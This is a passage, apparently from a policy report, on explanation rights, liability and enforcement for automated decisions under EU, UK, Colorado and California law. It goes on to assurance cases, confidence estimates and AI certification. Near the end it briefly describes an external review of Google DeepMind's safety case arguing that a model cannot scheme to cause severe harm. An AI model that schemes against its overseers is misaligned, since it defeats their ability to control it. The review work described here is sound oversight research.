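The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit check had actually used their data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be sufficient, but it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

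Trade secrets do not automatically defeat the request. The company must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

The one-neuron fraud score flagged a claimant who was born abroad and had made five late reports. The agency could give her such an explanation by saying, "With four late reports, the model would not have flagged you." If she knows that one of the five was on time, she can get the record corrected. But the model also would not have flagged her if she had been born in the country. If the agency gives only the first explanation, she will not discover the discrimination, even though what she was told is true.

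Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks for similar detail in its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). Someone refused a loan might need to know which data the lender used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system found. The guidance separates human *involvement*, which happens before a decision and can take the decision outside the rules, from human *intervention*, which the affected person requests afterwards. Spot checks do not count as intervention because the person has not asked for them. An organisation must normally respond to a request within a month. The regulator also wants organisations to track how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may indicate a faulty system.

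Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Colorado requires less. A deployer can disclose its use of such software through a public notice or a link. After an adverse decision, it has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the software's role in it. The affected person can then ask for the software's name and version and the types and sources of data it used. The law requires a human reviewer to have access to the principal factors behind the output, but doesn't expressly give the affected person that access. The attorney general's rules may add detail. People can correct false facts in their data but not the opinions, predictions or scores that the software produced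 from that data.

Colorado's reviewers must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the software's output, which is stricter than most definitions. But a deployer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase SB 26-189 does not define. If software rejects 980 applicants and all of them ask for a ten-minute review, the employer faces 163 hours of work and may argue that this is unreasonable, which would make the right weakest where the software decides about the most people.

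California lets businesses choose between allowing people to opt out of the automated process and offering them an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for some tools that assess applicants' ability, if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate.

None of these rights to an explanation requires the decision to be correct. Officials could have explained Robodebt's averaging fully and still demanded money that people did not owe. An explanation helps only if the claimant notices the mistake, has evidence against it and can reach someone with the power to correct it. The GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate, but accurate data can still produce a wrong result.

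### Who can sue, and whom?

If an organisation violates someone's rights under the GDPR, that person can complain to a regulator, go to court and claim compensation for any damage. The AI Act adds a right to complain to a regulator but no claim for compensation. The Commission proposed separate rules to make compensation claims easier, but withdrew them in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a lost job or benefit.

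Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new law. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting, unless it was knowing or repeated or can't be fixed. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time. With those resources, the department will probably have to ignore most individual complaints. California's privacy law also leaves these cases to the state, because it lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.

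People in Colorado can still sue under older laws, including those against discrimination. Under SB 26-189, courts in such cases divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. A contract cannot make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

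This should help when each company blames the other, but it does not ensure that the victim gets paid. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the employer 60% at fault and the developer 40%. If the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may get only $60,000, unless existing law makes the employer responsible for the whole amount. The applicant also has to show how each company contributed, and both can withhold trade secrets from their notices. In Europe, the SCHUFA judgment instead lets people hold the company that calculated the score directly to account.

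Michigan shows why the right to sue matters. In 2019, a federal appeals court allowed claimants wrongly accused by MiDAS to pursue a due process claim against agency officials. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the state's supreme court held that people could claim damages from the agency under the state constitution. The agency agreed to its $20 million settlement later that year. But the court recognised this right to damages only after the harm had occurred, and the process took the claimants about seven years.

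### The case for lighter rules

Supporters of lighter rules mainly argue that the stricter laws cost too much for what they achieve. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) recounts that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, warned when he signed the 2024 act that it created a "complex compliance regime". Levi and Ghaemmaghami report that critics called the requirements unworkable and said they would hold back innovation and fall hardest on small companies. A small landlord with perhaps thirty applications cannot spread the cost of an impact assessment the way a large lender with a million can.

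The Trump administration also objects to the duties on discrimination, arguing that such state laws harm American competitiveness and force developers to take account of race and sex. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 act, and the federal government moved to join the case. The conflict between fairness measures gives the objection about race and sex some basis, because equalising one error rate across groups can require different cut-offs for them. But a duty to test for discrimination does not by itself require different cut-offs, and without testing, nobody will know whether the software discriminates.

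Businesses also want clear rules in time to follow them. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) points out in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado will publish its final rules only shortly before they apply. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but that promise does not bind anyone later. Crenshaw asks for twelve months to comply, or for staged deadlines starting with the most important duties, such as human review. He also complains that the state has not estimated what the rules will cost. The criticism is fair, but without an estimate it is equally hard to show that the cost is excessive.

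European critics think even the recent changes do too little. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the delay postpones this problem without fixing it. Barczentewicz (2026) makes a similar complaint about data protection in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*. He says member states are cutting back the reform and leaving more to regulators, whose broad readings of the law made reform necessary.

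The argument about cost is strongest against duties that produce documents nobody uses. A public notice that "we may use automated tools" costs little but gives an applicant almost no information, and a long impact assessment can be just as uninformative. The argument is weaker against checks on results, which can be as inexpensive as the three-case check that would have exposed MiDAS. Yet no law discussed here expressly requires a deployer to investigate even three random decisions and publish how many were wrong.

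## Assurance cases and certification

An agency that did investigate its own decisions would still have to combine the results with other kinds of evidence. It cannot average a proof about payment rules, an error rate from a sample and a test of its officers, but it can use them all in an assurance case. To build one, the agency states a claim about the system, splits that claim into smaller ones and links each of these to evidence.

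Assurance cases come from safety engineering. The inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform led Britain's offshore industry to adopt safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety (Porter, Habli and colleagues, *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2022). Regulators in defence, aviation and health care often require them too.

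### The parts of a case

Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York developed in the 1990s. Its main parts are easy to illustrate with the benefits agency's fraud flag:

| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that could be true or false | Officers reverse at least 97% of wrong flags |
| Strategy | How smaller claims support a larger one | Argue separately about rules, errors, review and redress |
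| Context | Definitions and conditions | Version 3 of the model, new claims, January to June |
| Assumption | Something the author relies on without proving it | The mix of claimants will stay about the same |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Officers caught all 99 wrong flags planted in their work |

GSN builds on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday argument, in which a "warrant" connects evidence to a claim. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) gives the example of a knock at the door, which suggests that your friend has arrived only if you were expecting them at that time. Likewise, the 99 planted flags are evidence about ordinary review only if officers treated them like any other file.

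### A case for the fraud flag

Suppose the agency claims that accusing people of having been overpaid is acceptable when the model flags them and an officer agrees. It defines "acceptable" to mean that the accusations are lawful, at least nine in ten are right in every group of claimants, and nobody loses money before they can answer. Its case has four sub-claims. Engineers use the term "defeater" for an objection that would undermine a claim.

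| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful rules.** Every accusation has a ground in the statute and the required evidence behind it. | Independent legal advice, and a proof that the software blocks accusations without that evidence on file | A court reads the statute differently |
| **Error ceiling.** The model wrongly flags at most 5% of correctly paid claimants in every group. | Full investigation of a random sample from each group | The claimants have changed, or the investigators missed errors |
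| **Review.** Officers reverse at least 97% of wrong flags and at most 10% of right ones. | Settled cases planted in officers' normal work | Officers recognised the planted files, or now have less time |
| **Redress.** People can see the evidence and answer it before their payments stop. | Appeal records, and a survey of people who did not appeal | Letters go to old addresses, or the form has no field for the missing fact |

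The case fails with the figures from the earlier example, where officers reversed only 30% of wrong flags. A flawless proof about the rules cannot make up for this, because the main claim needs all four sub-claims. The agency could give officers more time and information, or make a weaker claim, such as that the flag is a reasonable way to choose which files to open.

An argument can also fail when every sub-claim is true. If officers caught 97% of wrong flags and dropped 10% of right ones, about 91% of all accusations would be right. But suppose again that the claimants fall into two equal groups, with 3% overpaid in the first and 1% in the second. Then 94% of accusations would be right in the first group and only 83% in the second, so the main claim would be false. More evidence for the sub-claims would not remove this defeater, because it concerns the step from the sub-claims to the conclusion.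 The agency would have to cut wrong flags in the second group to about 2.7% of correctly paid claimants, while still catching as many overpayments.

### From safety to ethics

Because the word "acceptable" covers more than physical safety, researchers have proposed templates for arguing about ethical claims.

Burr and Leslie's method, which Kaas and colleagues later developed as trustworthy and ethical assurance, lets the project team choose the goal, such as fairness. The team then works through a cycle of reflecting, acting and justifying, from the first plans until it retires the system. Much of the argument concerns the project as well as the software. A team that adjusts a model to satisfy a measure of fairness must also argue that the measure was the right one, perhaps because a representative group of experts and affected people chose it.

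Kaas and colleagues apply the method to a tool that predicts high blood pressure in people with type 2 diabetes. Its developers selected 42,000 of 476,000 patient records for training and testing. Anyone making a good assurance case for the tool would have to explain whose records made up the other 434,000, since patients with incomplete records may also get less care.

The York pattern by Porter and colleagues specifies more of the argument in advance. Under this pattern, a system is ethically acceptable if no affected person could reasonably reject the decision to use it. For each affected group, the team lists the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's control over their own lives, including whether they can give informed consent or opt out. It then compares the lists. No group may bear only risks, and a group that gains very little must receive compensation. The team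 also checks that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, it discusses the distribution of benefits and burdens with affected people or their representatives until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise.

With the fraud flag, taxpayers gain from recovered money, while correctly paid claimants risk a false accusation and get little in return. The agency might have to offer them something, such as also using its data to find people it has underpaid. Claimants cannot realistically opt out, because no other agency pays the benefit. Porter and colleagues suggest that a trusted regulator could consent for people who cannot do so individually, but that is weak protection if the regulator belongs to the same government as the agency.

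Trustworthy and ethical assurance is more flexible than the York pattern, and its simpler notation should make it easier for the public to follow. But a team using it could choose a narrow goal, such as equal error rates, and never argue that the system is worth having. The York pattern makes that argument hard to skip, though it leaves open, for example, how to measure psychological harm and how much of it is tolerable. Both papers illustrate their methods but don't test whether using them leads to better decisions.

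One way to stop a team from choosing convenient goals is to set the goals in a separate assessment. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) proposed this to the Council of Europe in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*. Developers and affected people would first identify which rights a system could harm, and the assurance case would then have to show what the developers had done about each one.

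### How much confidence a case deserves

The fraud case rests on five premises: the four sub-claims, and the inference that together they make the system acceptable. Suppose the agency is 95% confident in each. If the premises are independent, its confidence that all five are true is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

If the five premises are not independent, confidence in the whole case depends on how their failures overlap. It could be as low as 75% (1 − 5 × 0.05) if no two premises fail together, because the doubts then add up, or as high as 95% if they only fail together. To guarantee 95% for the whole case, the agency would need 99% confidence in each premise.

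Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did this calculation for part of a real template. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method by the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to an argument that an AI model does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The part they chose covers the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has seven components, and 95% confidence in the claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each. With lower illustrative figures of 60% to 90% for the main pieces of evidence, overall confidence was 20% when they multiplied the confidence levels and zero when they added up the doubts.

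Barrett and colleagues concluded that such high confidence would be very hard to reach, and that the overall figure may be a poor guide to safety. The components are not really independent, since the same staff and budget may support several of them. Adding any uncertain premise also lowers the result, so a more thorough case can look worse. If the fraud team split its review claim into two premises and was 95% confident in each, overall confidence would drop from 77% to 74%, even though the split might make the weak points easier to find. Barrett and colleagues still think the exercise is useful because it makes people examine each part of the argument.

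Separate lines of evidence for the same claim can raise confidence in it. If a random sample and an outside audit each had an independent 10% chance of misleading the agency, both would mislead it only 1% of the time. But if both relied on the same investigators to decide who had been overpaid, the investigators' mistakes could make both misleading.

People who write assurance cases professionally mostly avoid such numbers. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 of them. All 19 used some kind of review by colleagues or outsiders, and 12 looked for defeaters. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of these methods. Some feared that managers would trust a figure with no real basis. The interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts and had worked mainly on safety, so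 their views may not be typical. However, the paper cites evidence that supports their worry. An earlier attempt to reproduce the published examples of several numerical methods mostly failed or gave implausible results.

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) instead bases confidence on the number and severity of the doubts that an assurance case's authors have considered and dealt with. If a doubt remains, someone must assess the risk and explicitly accept it. This is a better basis for a decision about the fraud flag than "77%", because a minister can ask what the remaining doubts are. Its weakness is that nobody knows when to stop looking for doubts, so a short list may reflect a brief search rather than a sound system.

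### When the interested party writes the case

The organisation that wants to use a system usually writes the assurance case for it, and people who want a particular answer tend to notice the evidence that supports it. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will do this, and propose that the team attack its own argument first, followed by colleagues from elsewhere in the organisation and then outsiders. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and defence partly cancel out.

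There is some evidence that deliberately looking for faults helps. One of Diemert and colleagues' interviewees worked for an organisation that had already written several safety cases. When its staff began to search for defeaters, they found about 25 problems they had not seen before, and could not easily fix about 12 of them.

The comparison with a trial is too generous, though. Courts give both sides access to evidence and have an independent judge, whereas an outside reviewer may see only what the company publishes. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, had to work largely in this way when they reviewed a case that Google DeepMind had published about one of its models. The main claim was that the model could not cause "severe harm", but the case did not define severe harm or make clear which decision it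 was meant to support. For one premise, the company described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found little more than a short analogy with human employees. (The company may have intended the case as research. The reviewers judged it by the standards for a decision to deploy.)

The reviewers' procedure would also suit a benefits agency. They worked out for themselves how the system could cause harm, because the published case did not fully analyze this. They recommend that reviewers do this even when the developer supplies an analysis, and before reading it, so that the developer's assumptions do not limit their own. They also wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion. A counter-case against the fraud flag might begin with a claimant whose employer reports wages late every month, and argue that each safeguard would miss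 the resulting error.

A single round of review comments took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work for one person. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that reviewers usually work by hand and that large cases can run to hundreds of pages. This is a modest effort for a big agency, since half-hour reviews of all 6,500 fraud flags would take six times as much work, but a small employer could hardly spare the staff time. Burr and Leslie argue that the effort should be proportionate to the risk, so a low-risk project needs only a brief case.

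Critics also worry that a polished assurance case could shield a bad system from criticism. Burr and Leslie answer that a visible argument is easier to attack than a vague promise, because readers can see which step lacks support. This is true only if the organisation publishes the case and critics can make it respond.

### What certificates and standards cover in 2026

A deployer that buys software is more likely to receive a certificate than an assurance case. The best-known international standard for AI management is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It requires an organisation to have policies for AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its systems, run internal audits and correct problems. A certificate means an outside body has checked these arrangements within a stated scope.

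The certificate does not cover the accuracy or fairness of a particular model, and the standard sets no maximum error rate. An agency could hold the certificate while three quarters of its fraud flags were wrong, if it had assessed and managed the risk as its procedures required. In the fraud case, the certificate would be reasonable evidence that someone is responsible for monitoring the model, but not that the model meets the error ceiling. A buyer also needs to check the certificate's scope, because it may leave out the product on sale.

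The EU AI Act is about products, but for most high-risk uses it relies on the developer's assessment of its own system, which ISO/IEC calls a first-party assessment. A company that sells software for hiring, credit scoring or benefits will check its system against the act, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark without involving an outside body. Regulators can inspect the documents later.

Technical standards are supposed to make these self-assessments consistent. If a developer follows a European standard that the Commission has formally recognised under the act, it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 does not have this status. Until the delayed European standards are ready, each developer has to work out for itself what the act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

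The UK government is trying to improve the work of companies that check AI systems. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the UK AI assurance market, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It found that the quality of their services was unclear, that they struggled to hire people with the right mix of skills, and that the firms they assessed often would not share enough information. It also found little joint research on new methods.

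The government considered three remedies: certifying individual professionals, certifying the procedures they use, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with the professionals because best practice is still changing, so certifying a procedure now might suggest a consensus that does not exist, and because firms' services vary too much for general accreditation requirements. The roadmap left out certification of AI products. Even if the roadmap succeeds, a benefits agency that can hire a qualified auditor will still be unable to buy a fraud model certified under the scheme.

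Progress has been slow. The government promised a consortium in September 2025, and the industry body techUK reported its launch in June 2026 in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the other founding members include the national accreditation service, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. The consortium's first tasks are a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that auditors need from the firms they assess. techUK's *One year on* (2026), written for a meeting on 28 September, describes all three as still under way. The National Physical Laboratory has opened a Centre for AI Measurement to develop common ways of measuring performance, without which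 buyers cannot easily compare two auditors' findings.
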